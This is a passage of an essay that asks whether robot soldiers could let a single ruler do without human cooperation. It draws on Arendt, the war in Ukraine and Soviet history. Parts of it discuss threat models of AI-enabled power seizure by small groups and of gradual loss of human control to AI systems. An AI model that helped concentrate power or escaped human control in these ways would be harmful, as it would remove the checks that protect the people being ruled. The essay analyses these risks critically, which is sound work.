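This also fills a gap in Arendt's account, since she describes a man who has the button but does not explain how he got it. If he began as an ordinary president or general, he would first have needed many people to build and buy his army, and they might have stopped him. A man who stole a finished army would not have needed their support.

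### A few rulers instead of one

Arendt's exception involves "one man with a push button", but most of these writers have a small group in mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that leaders with automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on "a much smaller coalition of supporters". For a fuller discussion, they refer readers to a work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar called *Could a Small Group Use AI to Seize Power?*

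Twenty rulers acting together would still have power in Arendt's sense, but that would do little to protect the millions of people they ruled. A king who needed ten thousand soldiers had to worry about what their families thought of him, while twenty rulers can stay united by sharing the proceeds and watching one another.

Chamayou argues that automation could let so few people direct so much violence because it shifts control from subordinates to their superiors. He disagrees with those who think it takes control away from human beings in general. He retells a story from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, in which a four-star general spent hours in his office watching video from a Predator drone, then telephoned the order to fire and chose the type of bomb himself.

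With automated weapons, the general would not have to watch. He could set the rule by which the machines choose their targets, and every later attack would follow from that one decision. Chamayou's example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the American military used a program called "bugsplat" to estimate how many civilians each planned airstrike would kill. For twenty-two of the strikes, the estimate was more than thirty. General Tommy Franks approved all twenty-two, accepting more than 660 expected civilian deaths in a single decision, though pilots still had to drop the bombs.

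In practice, Arendt's phrase "whomever he pleased" could mean everyone who fits a description the ruler chooses, such as having attended a certain demonstration. No ruler has time to pick out thousands of victims individually, but the machines could find the people who matched the description.

The machines might also be very small. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit into one large aircraft hangar. They allow each drone a space of four by four by two centimetres, which is 32 cubic centimetres, not 16, so their ten billion drones would need a second hangar. The mistake hardly matters to the argument, because whoever controlled two such hangars would have no use for a large army.

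### A change by degrees

Arendt imagines robot soldiers eliminating the human factor "completely", as if this would happen all at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace people gradually, for reasons that may look sensible at the time. A country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Machines may also cost less, and they don't take bribes or build a following. The public might see lower crime and better services while its influence declined.

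Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it needs less of their money, even though it still needs some of them to run the country. Soldiers could lose their influence in the same way, long before a ruler dismissed the last of them. This account explains the stages between a large army and no army better than Arendt's does.

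Competition between countries could also lead governments that don't want to oppress anyone to replace soldiers with machines. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." If Kendall was right, democracies would do so for purely military reasons, and a later government might use the same machines at home.

Chamayou thought the equipment was already being adopted for use inside the United States in 2012. The US border police had tested a balloon with cameras on the Mexican border and wanted to buy it. A sheriff's office north of Houston had bought a drone and was open to arming it with tear gas, rubber bullets or Tasers. Neither was anything like a robot army, and the sheriff still answered to voters. But Chamayou worried that people who had not stopped their government from using drones abroad might notice too late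 that the police were acquiring them.

In the worst case of the gradual version, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, politicians come to depend on AI for advice and for drafting laws until they too lose control of the important decisions. That outcome is closer to "rule by Nobody" than to a push-button ruler. Arendt used the phrase elsewhere in *On Violence* for bureaucracy, in which citizens cannot find anyone to hold responsible. She did not connect it with the robot soldiers, who in her sentence still have a master.

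### Why automation might succeed where better weapons failed

In 1937 Borkenau predicted that modern weapons would end revolutions, yet in 1979 the Shah of Iran's well-equipped army declared itself neutral and let his government fall. Someone could say that writers who now expect drones to make rulers safe are repeating Borkenau's mistake.

The best reply from those who hold this view is that earlier weapons made soldiers more effective but did not replace them. The Shah's tanks were useless to him without crews. Kulveit and colleagues draw the same distinction for the work of government in general, arguing that earlier inventions mainly added to what people could do, whereas AI could take over from them. Their example is the pocket calculator, which does the arithmetic but needs a person who knows what to calculate. A tank likewise needs people to find its targets, unlike a machine that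 finds its own.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that machines could stay loyal longer than people. A government could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and repeatedly replace its workforce with fresh copies. Assad's soldiers abandoned him once they expected him to lose, but copies of a program would keep fighting however badly the war went.

The distinction between helping soldiers and replacing them is less sharp than this reply suggests, since a machine gun also does the work of many riflemen. Borkenau was also partly right. Franco won the war in Spain with the help of German and Italian aircraft, and he ruled until he died in 1975. The German airmen who bombed Spanish towns had no more in common with the people there than the Soviet soldiers had with the people of Budapest. Because these crews would not refuse to bomb, they served Franco's purposes nearly as well as robots would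 have.

But even Franco needed Hitler and Mussolini to send those crews, and he needed Spaniards to police the country afterwards. Every army so far has had people in it, so past revolutions are not evidence of what would happen to a ruler who needed neither crews nor police. Kulveit and colleagues make the same observation about institutions generally, arguing that people underestimate how much governments' need for them has protected them, because nobody has ever seen a government that did not need people. The failure of Borkenau's forecast therefore does not refute the new one about machines, but the new one has no precedent to support it either. Its strength depends on whether machines replace soldiers or only move the people a ruler needs to other jobs.

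## How many people an automated force still needs

So far, machines have mostly moved people to other jobs. Arendt's exception requires machines to eliminate the human factor "completely". But people have to design, build, supply, repair and command an armed machine, and a ruler may never be able to do without them.

### The human core of unmanned war

*Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025) makes the military case for this view. Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, argues in the Texas National Security Review that Western governments are wrong to expect machines to make up for shrinking armies. Similar forecasts have a poor record. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the American military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025, but in 2024 it still had 1.28 million people on active duty. "Push-button warfare" was already an old idea when Arendt wrote, as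 journalists had used the phrase between 1945 and 1950. In 1952, during the Korean War, a cartoonist drew a soldier knee-deep in a snowy foxhole, shouting to ask who had the button.

Ferguson also expects an enemy who cannot reach soldiers to attack the people behind the machines, such as engineers, factory workers, operators and logisticians. In 2024, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill Armin Papperger, the head of a German arms company that supplies Ukraine. Russia would have had little reason to kill him if the supply of weapons did not depend on people like him.

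This is good evidence that the human factor survives in wars between well-armed states. Ferguson thinks such wars come to need masses of infantry because each side finds ways to counter the other's machines. An unarmed crowd cannot counter them or hunt down engineers. He also counts the leaders who decide when to start and stop a war as part of its human core. By that definition, even the army Arendt imagined, in which the ruler is the only person, would have a human core.

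Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. A push-button ruler would not want such weapons, because he needs machines that he controls and nobody else can stop. The US Defense Department's definition, which they quote, is more useful here. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers only the attack and leaves out the people who prepare it.

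### Weapons that find their own targets

In the air, machines now often do the last part of an attack alone. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September. The Hornet is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can search for a target before it dives. AI guided and aimed most of these strikes.

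In the Ukrainian defence ministry's account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a chosen area. The onboard computer then takes over, analysing the camera images and handling navigation and targeting for the final approach.

AI guidance is meant to defeat jamming. According to the military website Trench Art, it became common on small quadcopters in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and it can complete a strike after the operator has lost contact. But the operator can't call the drone back after losing contact, so he has to act on any doubts earlier, before he knows exactly what the drone will hit.

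Russia may be using similar weapons. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of New York Times reporting, describes a small winged drone that was flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July when it hit a wall. The wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the drone's remains believe they can prove that AI chose the final target.

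Some military drone systems now make decisions about strikes, but people still decide roughly where they may look. In September, a Swedish drone with NATO backing picked a target and bombed it, though Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map a person had drawn. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions with Swarmer, software that works out which drone in a group should strike first.

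*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) cites a much lower estimate from the head of the company Ark Robotics, who thinks that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is compatible with the Hornet figures if he means systems that need no operator from launch to impact.

### Ground robots and humanoids

On the ground, people do more of the work. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes Russian reports from early November that 28 armed Ukrainian robots had attacked near Lyman, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed with explosives. No soldiers took part, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), and Russian drones defeated the assault.

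"No soldiers" means that nobody advanced beside the robots, but people may still have steered them. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), written in April after an earlier and more successful attack, explains that people still operate most ground robots remotely. The machines therefore do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, but an operator survives when his robot is destroyed.

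The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September, describes such operators at work. Soldiers of NC13, a Ukrainian robot unit, sat at screens with controllers in their hands and fired a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. Their corps wanted to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. But Bidochko reports that combat makes up only 2 per cent of ground robots' tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, and nearly all the rest is carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

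Some robots now drive themselves. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) reported in November that one had covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and during the drive the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. A few days later, in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, Katola (2026) described a longer mission of the same kind, which the manufacturer calls the first in the world.

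A robot with legs and hands could take over more of a soldier's or policeman's work. The American company Foundation is developing one called Phantom. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video from May in which Phantom gingerly loads a mortar. Foundation says it has a $24 million contract with the Pentagon and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants to reduce human involvement gradually where speed matters, for example when a robot has less than a minute to act. For now, people must still decide where a shell loaded by a robot should land.

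General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, can control robots to some extent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that today's models cannot control a humanoid unaided and that success depends heavily on how a model is connected to the robot. Models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but they can navigate and handle objects when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

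People do much of that training by hand. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the demonstrations. A ruler would need these demonstrators only once for each task, because he could copy the trained model to every robot he owned.

### Crews, mechanics and spare parts

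According to Bidochko, each additional drone generally needs another operator, and larger fleets require software that lets one person supervise several machines. *UGV Operator*, a Ukrainian Ministry of Defence advertisement for a job with unmanned ground vehicles, lists duties beyond steering, including preparing the robot for its mission and monitoring its condition.

Ukrainian brigades also place workshops of ten to twelve people in their unmanned-systems battalions, as the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* explains. The staff diagnose faults, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians find a new way to jam them. A Lithuanian organisation has developed a vehicle for repairs nearer the front, which carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment for two days at a time.

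The people who support ground robots have plenty to do. Near Kupiansk, robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four, a commander said in Mukhina (2026), *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. Soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat from drones to recover a robot that gets stuck in mud or runs out of battery, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

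Units also depend on spare parts. According to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a Russian missile or a missing delivery from China can leave units without robots if they buy from only one or two makers, but if they buy from many, they need specialists who can maintain a dozen systems. They also rely on people further from the front, including workers at more than 200 manufacturers, teachers at schools for operators, and the staff of Starlink, the American satellite network that carries many of the control signals.

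Robots still reduce the need for infantry. Small Wars Journal describes a single robot, of a kind that costs $10,000 to $30,000, holding ground that would otherwise have required soldiers. But battery life and ammunition limit what such a robot can do, and training its operator is harder than it looks.

### Counting the people who could refuse

Suppose a ruler orders his forces to fire on ten thousand people in a city square. If *n* people are able to carry out the attack and at least *k* are needed, the order fails once *n* − *k* + 1 refuse. The table compares a battalion of conscripts, a unit of remotely piloted drones and an autonomous swarm.

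The table's numbers are assumptions, except for the ratio of one operator per drone, which comes from Bidochko, and the workshop of twelve, which is the Modern War Institute's upper figure. The last two rows also assume that each person decides independently.

| | Conscript battalion | Remotely piloted drones | Autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack (*n*) | 400 riflemen | 20 operators | 3 people who can launch it |
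| Number who are enough (*k*) | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Refusals needed to stop the attack | 201 | 11 | 3 |
| Support staff | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of stopping it if each person has a 10% chance of refusing | Almost none | Less than 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of stopping it if each person has a 60% chance of refusing | Almost certain | 76% | 22% |

The table leaves out commanders, since a ruler can replace a general who refuses, as Deng did with Xu. It also assumes that the weapons are ready for use, so the support staff could prevent a later attack but not this one.

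When few people object, the swarm is the easiest of the three to stop, because three objectors are enough, though the chance of stopping it is still tiny. When most people object, the order reverses, and the battalion almost certainly fails to attack while the swarm still attacks nearly four times out of five. In Arendt's examples of collapsing governments, most people object, so automation would make the most difference in the cases she relied on.

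Soldiers watch one another instead of deciding independently whether to obey, and the ruler doesn't choose his helpers at random. In an army where most men would refuse, it is much easier to find one reliable person to launch a swarm than two hundred reliable riflemen.

That person could be the ruler himself. If he can launch the swarm without anyone's help, other people's refusals won't stop the attack, and for as long as it lasts he is Arendt's man with the push button. He needs only control of the launch and enough machines ready to fly, even if the factories and workshops still depend on people.

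He would have good reason to keep that control to himself. Giving a hundred officers access would protect him against refusal, since only one of them would need to obey, but any of them could then launch the swarm against him.

### Programmers and electricians

Governing takes longer than a single attack, and a ruler who wants to use his machines for years will need people in a workshop to keep them running. Berkowitz acknowledges in Amor Mundi that people must build, program and maintain drones, and that "no tyrant is fully autonomous". But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can justify arresting and killing dissenters. If he is right, a ruler who replaces soldiers with technicians gains more dependable helpers, even if he needs just as many.

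His argument is strongest for people who work far from the killing. Kingston (2025), an essayist who writes about drones and political power, points out that the same software can steer a civilian car or a military vehicle. An engineer who improves it may never learn who used it against whom. The argument is weaker for mechanics. Reuters interviewed a Ukrainian mechanic, call sign Chimera, who prepares robots to carry explosives into Russian dugouts and knows what they are for. A mechanic in a dictator's workshop would also know, and might have relatives in the square.

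Drone operators are an awkward case for Berkowitz because they are far from their victims but can see them on a screen, which makes them more like marksmen than electricians. An operator who replaces a rifleman still sees what he is doing, and refusing is less dangerous for him because he is not standing in front of an angry crowd.

Technicians also have more time to reconsider than soldiers do. A rifleman may have seconds, with an officer beside him and a court martial waiting if he disobeys, while a programmer has months and in many countries can resign. Duncan reports that disputes over military AI led to protests and a handful of resignations in the industry in 2026, including that of a leading robotics expert at OpenAI. This counts against Berkowitz, because resigning is much easier than mutiny. But a programmer may also go for months without ever facing a clear choice, whereas Lussu,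 the Italian officer with an enemy soldier in his sights, could not avoid one.

How much a resignation matters depends on how easily the ruler can find a replacement. OpenAI, for example, went on working with the military. A government that loses one supplier can often turn to another, and it can hire programmers abroad who have no ties to its own population, much as Moscow sent soldiers to Budapest who could not speak to the people there. A specialist who understands a dozen kinds of robot and works in the unit every day is harder to replace, so twelve such specialists could cause a ruler more trouble than twelve riflemen.

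Mechanics and programmers who refused to work would weaken an automated force only slowly. A soldier can refuse every new order, but a programmer who resigns leaves his software behind, and the ruler can go on copying it. Mechanics are somewhere in between, because their refusal takes effect as the machines break down. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, a brigade with a hundred robots would run out in 20 to 50 days if nobody repaired or replaced any. The robots would last much longer against people without drones or mines, perhaps long enough for a ruler to train new mechanics.

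A supplier can sometimes act faster than that. Kingston warns that companies could withhold licences and upgrades, or use a hidden switch to disable weapons remotely. They could therefore refuse effectively even after delivery, but the decision would belong to a company or the government that regulates it. It would protect a dictator's own subjects only if the people holding the switch cared about them. He could try to avoid depending on a supplier by making his own weapons.

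Kingston also expects the workforce to shrink. China is building "dark factories", which are so automated that they can run with the lights off, and he fears that workers will lose the power to stop production by striking. This is the best objection to the claim that armed machines will always need people to build them. But people may be needed to repair robots for longer than they are needed to make them, because a workshop in Ukraine has to deal with whatever damage comes back from the front, while an assembly line repeats the same task.

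### From the battlefield to the street

Most of the support figures come from a war in which the enemy jams radio signals, lays mines and hunts robots with drones. A ruler facing unarmed protesters would have few of these problems. His technicians could scan the streets of the capital, as the Ukrainian soldiers scanned their 20-kilometre route, and take as long as they needed. They could also set up charging stations where nobody would bomb them. He would probably need fewer operators and mechanics per machine than an army at the front.

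Choosing the right people would be harder. A drone over a Russian depot may find its target by recognising a type of vehicle, but in a capital city the ruler's supporters, officials and relatives walk the same streets as his opponents. Arresting someone is also a different task from killing him. Reuters reports that at least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, so a machine can take a willing prisoner. But it also reports that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building as infantry can. A government would still need policemen for searches and arrests.

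Surveillance could change sooner. Duncan mentions a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI-powered drones might one day follow every civilian. A ruler with such drones would have little need for informers.

In January 2026 Iran's government still relied on men with guns to suppress protests. The war in Ukraine is between armies, so it is not evidence of whether any other government has handed part of this work to armed machines. A government that wanted to do so could keep its police for everyday work and hold a swarm of these machines in reserve in case the police refused to shoot.

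## Whether killing at will amounts to ruling

Suppose a ruler has everything the exception requires: robot soldiers that obey only him, can pick one person out of a crowd, and need no crews, mechanics or suppliers. Even then, Arendt writes only that his violence might no longer depend on power, not that it would become power.

It is still unclear whether a man who can kill anyone could run a country or only wreck one.

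### Destruction, obedience and cooperation

A man with robot soldiers might want to destroy people, to make them obey under threat, or to have them work and think for him. Arendt grants him the first in her sentence about robot soldiers and the second three pages later, where she writes that a gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience". With a robot on every corner, he could impose a curfew, empty a square or stop people from meeting. Dictators demand a lot of this kind of obedience, and one who wanted only quiet streets might demand nothing more.

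Cooperation is harder to extort because the ruler often can't specify what he wants. A robber can order a cashier to open the safe and then see whether she has done it. He can't usefully order her to point out accounting mistakes he doesn't know about, because she can say there aren't any. This difficulty would remain even if we followed Lukes rather than Arendt and counted coercion as a form of power.

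More violence doesn't solve this problem, as a little algebra shows. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler punishes a worker who does a job badly on purpose, and *q* the chance that he punishes one who does it as well as possible. Let *L* be the harm the punishment does to the worker, and *c* the effort of doing the job well. Fear gives the worker a reason to do the job well only if (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. With a curfew, *p* is close to 1 and *q* close to 0, so even a mild threat works. With skilled work, the ruler may be unable to tell sabotage from bad luck. If he punishes 30 per cent of careless workers but also 25 per cent of careful ones, carelessness adds only five percentage points to the risk. Robot soldiers let him make *L* as large as he likes, but they don't help him tell careless workers from careful ones.

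### How terror keeps people apart

Arendt thought the twentieth century had already shown what happens when a government relies on fear for everything. Terror, in her sense, depends almost entirely on people being isolated from one another, and informers keep them isolated. When anyone might be an informer, paid or not, a worker can't safely complain to the man at the next bench, so neither learns that the other agrees with him.

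Arendt says that a totalitarian dictator, unlike an ordinary one, attacks his supporters as well as his enemies, because he fears any group that can act together. Stalin's treatment of his inner circle fits this description. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick found that he encouraged his closest associates to inform on one another and sometimes set traps for them.

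Stalin's terror also hurt his own projects by killing people they needed. Khlevniuk's *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, a history of the secret police's economic activities, reports almost 700,000 executions between August 1937 and November 1938. Many of the dead were able-bodied workers and specialists, whom the police's construction sites were always short of.

The history of the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, supports what Arendt says about informers. In *The Forty Days of Kengir*, Solzhenitsyn (1973) mentions "hunting stoolies" together with strikes and rebellions among the things prisoners did in the special camps for supposedly dangerous offenders. Pocius (2026), in *Kengyro sukilimas Stepių lageryje 1954 m*, a Lithuanian study of the camp uprisings, cites Nikolai Formozov's view that strikes were both an alternative to killing collaborators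 and a continuation of it. Prisoners found it easier to organise after informing had become dangerous.

### Why Stalin's successors cut back the terror

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within three weeks his successors had announced an amnesty that emptied much of the Gulag. Arendt thought his officials acted out of fear of "paralysis of the whole country" rather than of an uprising, since she considered terror the best safeguard against insurrection. She wrote before historians could read the police files, and her main evidence was Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle*, which she considered the best documentation of Stalin's rule in existence.

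The files support Arendt on the officials' motives. Tikhonov, in *The End of the Gulag*, found that the amnesty closely followed a 1951 plan by Mamulov, a deputy minister, to move 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would work for wages. The ministry rejected the plan, but two years later the amnesty freed about 1.5 million people convicted of nearly the same mix of offences. The plan was a response to what officials knew about the camps, which cost more than they produced and were turning petty offenders into professional criminals, and moral objections played no part in it.

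Gulag managers had unlimited means of punishment but still preferred to bargain with prisoners. Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, puts labour productivity in the Gulag's enterprises at 50 to 60 per cent of that in comparable civilian ones. The camp authorities tried to raise it by paying prisoners and shortening the sentences of those who exceeded their targets. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, had abolished such reductions in 1939. After the war, Khlevniuk writes, Gulag managers campaigned to bring them back, although they lost a worker with every early release.

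Prisoners and their bosses also falsified output figures, a practice so common that it had a name in the camps, *tufta*. It often saved prisoners' lives, and it made the bosses look successful. One would expect this when a ruler punishes bad results but cannot check them.

"Paralysis" is too strong, however. Khlevniuk estimates that forced labour made up about 7 per cent of the workforce in industry, construction and transport in 1950. The police ministry roughly doubled its construction work between 1949 and 1952. Much of that work was wasteful, including an Arctic railway that was never finished, but the waste did not bring the country to a halt.

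Fear also benefited the state outside the camps. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) adapts an economic model in which the threat of unemployment disciplines workers, replacing unemployment with imprisonment. In this version, the threat lets the state pay free workers less. But fear did not keep workers in their jobs. Sokolov reports that turnover in construction reached 64 per cent in 1947, despite harsh laws against quitting.

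Stalin's associates also had a more personal reason to stop, since any of them might have been next. Etty, in *Khrushchev's 'Secret Speech'*, describes fear and mistrust that were beginning to consume the leadership by 1953. Fear for their own lives helps explain why they ended the purges, but the cost of the camps better explains why they released a million thieves and petty offenders.

Arendt was also too quick to set insurrection aside. The amnesty left most political prisoners in the camps, and they staged uprisings in 1953 and 1954. At Kengir, in Kazakhstan, more than 5,000 prisoners governed themselves for forty days under an elected commission, until the authorities sent in tanks. Pocius credits the uprisings with forcing the police ministry to relax the special camps, but he considers their influence on the top leadership an open question. Sokolov thinks they hastened the end of the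 Gulag. The uprisings broke out only after the terror had begun to ease, which fits Arendt's view that terror at full strength prevents revolt.

Coercion did not disappear either. According to *Khrushchev's Gulag*, giant camps in remote regions survived until at least 1964, and convict labour still paid for the prisons.

So Arendt was right that rule by fear defeated some of its own purposes, and that the people running it noticed. But they could do little about it while Stalin lived. According to a review of Fitzpatrick's book in Australian Book Review, officials devised plans for radical change in the 1940s and early 1950s, but shelved them because Stalin was not interested. Terror may therefore continue until the ruler who wants it dies, and the push-button ruler would not even have officials waiting for his death.

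### A strike at the power grid

Suppose this ruler's robot soldiers control the capital, but people still run the electricity grid, and one morning the operators, engineers and repair crews all stay at home. The grid's supply has to match demand second by second, so operators in control rooms normally start and stop power stations as demand changes. If supply falls too far short, automatic switches disconnect whole districts to protect the equipment.

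A commander of robot soldiers could have every striking grid worker killed by the evening, but then nobody would be left to run the grid. He can credibly threaten to kill the first ten strikers but not the last ten, because he needs them. The strikers' difficulty is that nobody wants to be among the first ten.

Threats could well break the strike. In July 1953, 350 prisoners at Vorkuta, a coal-mining centre above the Arctic Circle, refused to work. The authorities offered a nine-hour day and one letter home a month, but the strike spread. By the end of the month it involved 15,604 prisoners, by the authorities' count, and had stopped several mines and the building of a power station. Then guards moved their machine guns into plain view and broadcast an ultimatum. Most of the strikers returned to work within days. When one section held out, troops opened fire and killed dozens of prisoners.

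The guards at Vorkuta needed men to dig coal, and that work was easy to check because anyone can see whether a wagon is full. The operators' work is harder to check.

| What the ruler demands | How he would know whether they had done it | What the threat gets him |
|---|---|---|
| Come back to the control room | He can count them | Attendance |
| Reconnect the government district | The lights come on | The work itself |
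| Find out why a line keeps failing | He can time them, but doesn't know how long it should take | Slow work, or a false explanation |
| Report any transformer that is about to fail | Silence could mean that there is nothing to report | Very little |
| Train more operators | He can examine the trainees if he has an expert he trusts | Classes, but perhaps poor ones |

The grid might run for months on the first two rows, but equipment would wear out, and a storm would eventually cause faults that nobody had a good reason to find quickly. If the ruler shot an engineer after every blackout, the others would learn to hide problems, as the Gulag's managers did. He might do better to offer them money, safety for their families or a say in how he treats the city. If he did, the engineers would have won concessions by acting together to withhold their work, which is power in Arendt's sense.

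Something similar happened in Northern Ireland in May 1974, when Protestant loyalists opposed to a power-sharing government called a general strike and workers cut the electricity supply. Britain had thousands of soldiers there, but they could not run the power stations without the engineers. The power-sharing government fell after two weeks. Unlike the British government, the push-button ruler would be willing to shoot the engineers, but killing them would not have restored the electricity.

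The strike might still fail, though. A blackout also stops water pumps and hospital equipment, so the strikers and their neighbours would suffer from the first day. The ruler's robots need charging, but if he had enough generators and fuel, he could keep them running and wait for the strikers to give in.

### If machines also run the grid

The ruler might also have machines that can do the operators' work. If they handled only routine tasks, a strike would do little harm until something unusual broke. He would then need a few specialists, whom he could pay very well without having to listen to anyone else.

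If the machines could also handle the unusual faults, the strikers would have nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose their leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers. They also point out that people stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over. By the time anyone wanted to strike, few human operators might be left, and everyone else could not run the grid even if they captured it.

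Machines could also replace the informers. Stalin's informers were useful to him but also a weakness, because they could lie, settle private scores or stop reporting. A ruler with software that followed everyone's conversations and movements would no longer depend on them. The software could also find two people who were beginning to organise, without the ruler first having to make all friends suspect one another.

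Better surveillance would help the ruler less in controlling skilled work. To catch an engineer who kept quiet about a failing transformer, a machine would itself have to recognise the problem. A machine that could do this reliably could do much of the engineer's job, so by the time the ruler could force engineers to do their best, he would hardly need them.

Full automation would also remove a ruler's reason for turning terror on his own supporters. Stalin attacked his officials because he needed people who could act together and feared what they might do. A ruler who needed no officials might even kill fewer people than Stalin did, and his rule could be much more stable.

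This changes what we can predict from the Soviet case. Terror did so much damage there because the state depended on the people it terrorised. Kulveit and colleagues write that past regimes in general relied on people, and so eventually fell if they failed to meet basic human needs. If machines grew the food, ran the power stations and guarded both, a ruler could let his subjects go hungry without endangering himself.

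### What the ruler would have

As long as people still do the work, Arendt's judgment that violence "itself results in impotence" applies almost unchanged to the push-button ruler. He could kill the engineers, but he could not make them care about keeping the electricity on. The country would slowly deteriorate, and every threat would give people another reason to hide things from him.

Once machines do the work, a man who commands robot soldiers still has no power in Arendt's sense, but he no longer misses it. People normally want power because they can't get much done alone, and he could do almost anything without help. But he could not make anyone agree with him or get praise he could trust. Arendt thought people are political beings because they can join with others and begin something new, and he would have nobody to begin anything with. This is a real loss, but it would be little comfort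 to his subjects, who would have lost the same thing and could also be killed at any moment.

Whether a man who can kill at will with robot soldiers "rules" is partly a question about words. In ordinary English he does, because people obey him or die, but for Arendt he only dominates them. Her distinction matters in practice while he needs their cooperation, because they can refuse him that cooperation. If he needed nothing from them, the distinction would lose that use, and their safety would depend on his goodwill or on someone taking the robots away from him.

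### Rule by Nobody

This assumes that the man with the button remains in charge. If he does not, the result would be closer to "rule by Nobody", Arendt's name for bureaucracy, which she insisted is still a form of rule. She argued that if tyranny means government that does not have to answer for itself, rule by Nobody is the worst kind, since citizens have no one to question, argue with or put pressure on.

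An automated state could develop in this direction even if it began with one man. He could not personally decide who gets electricity, who is watched and who is arrested, so he would leave most of this to the machines and rely on their summaries. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that politicians could lose control in this way, doubt that people could closely supervise AI systems doing so much work so quickly. Arendt quoted a similar fear from the 1960s, that rulers might come to depend on advice that served abstract problems instead of human purposes, after an "artificial brain" had altered those problems unpredictably. Her footnote appears to credit this to Sakharov. She was mocking people who believed computers could think, so she probably did not mean it as a forecast.

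One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the machines would stop if the man ordered them to. If they would, he is in charge, however little he understands of what they do. If not, he has become another of their subjects, perhaps without noticing.

The tyrant's death would be another test. Stalin's death mattered so much because other people took over and wanted something different. Robot soldiers might pass to whoever had the password, or they might keep carrying out a dead man's last instructions, with no tyrant left to overthrow or persuade.

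The bureaucracies Arendt had in mind at least consisted of people, so even a prisoner in the Gulag had someone to write to. In 1952 Alexander Ivanov, a prisoner at one of the northern camps, sent two letters to the Soviet government describing torture by guards and other inmates. Alexopoulos (2008) recounts that the second reached Beria, who was not a humane man, and that the investigation that followed led to the arrest of several camp officials. An automated apparatus could receive such a letter and file it correctly with no one there to read it.

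## Proposals to preserve or replace the soldier's refusal

If automated forces leave fewer soldiers who can refuse an order to kill, someone or something else may have to refuse. Diplomats and legislators want rules that keep a person involved in the decision to kill. The AI company Anthropic has refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. It also trains the models to refuse some requests, and a group of legal scholars would require AI that works for governments to do much the same.

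### A person in the decision

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but that wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In another United Nations transcript from the same month, Turkey states that it does not understand the text to require constant, direct control at every phase.

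On 21 November the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to work on an agreement. They put off deciding whether it would be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the parties decide by consensus, so any country can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

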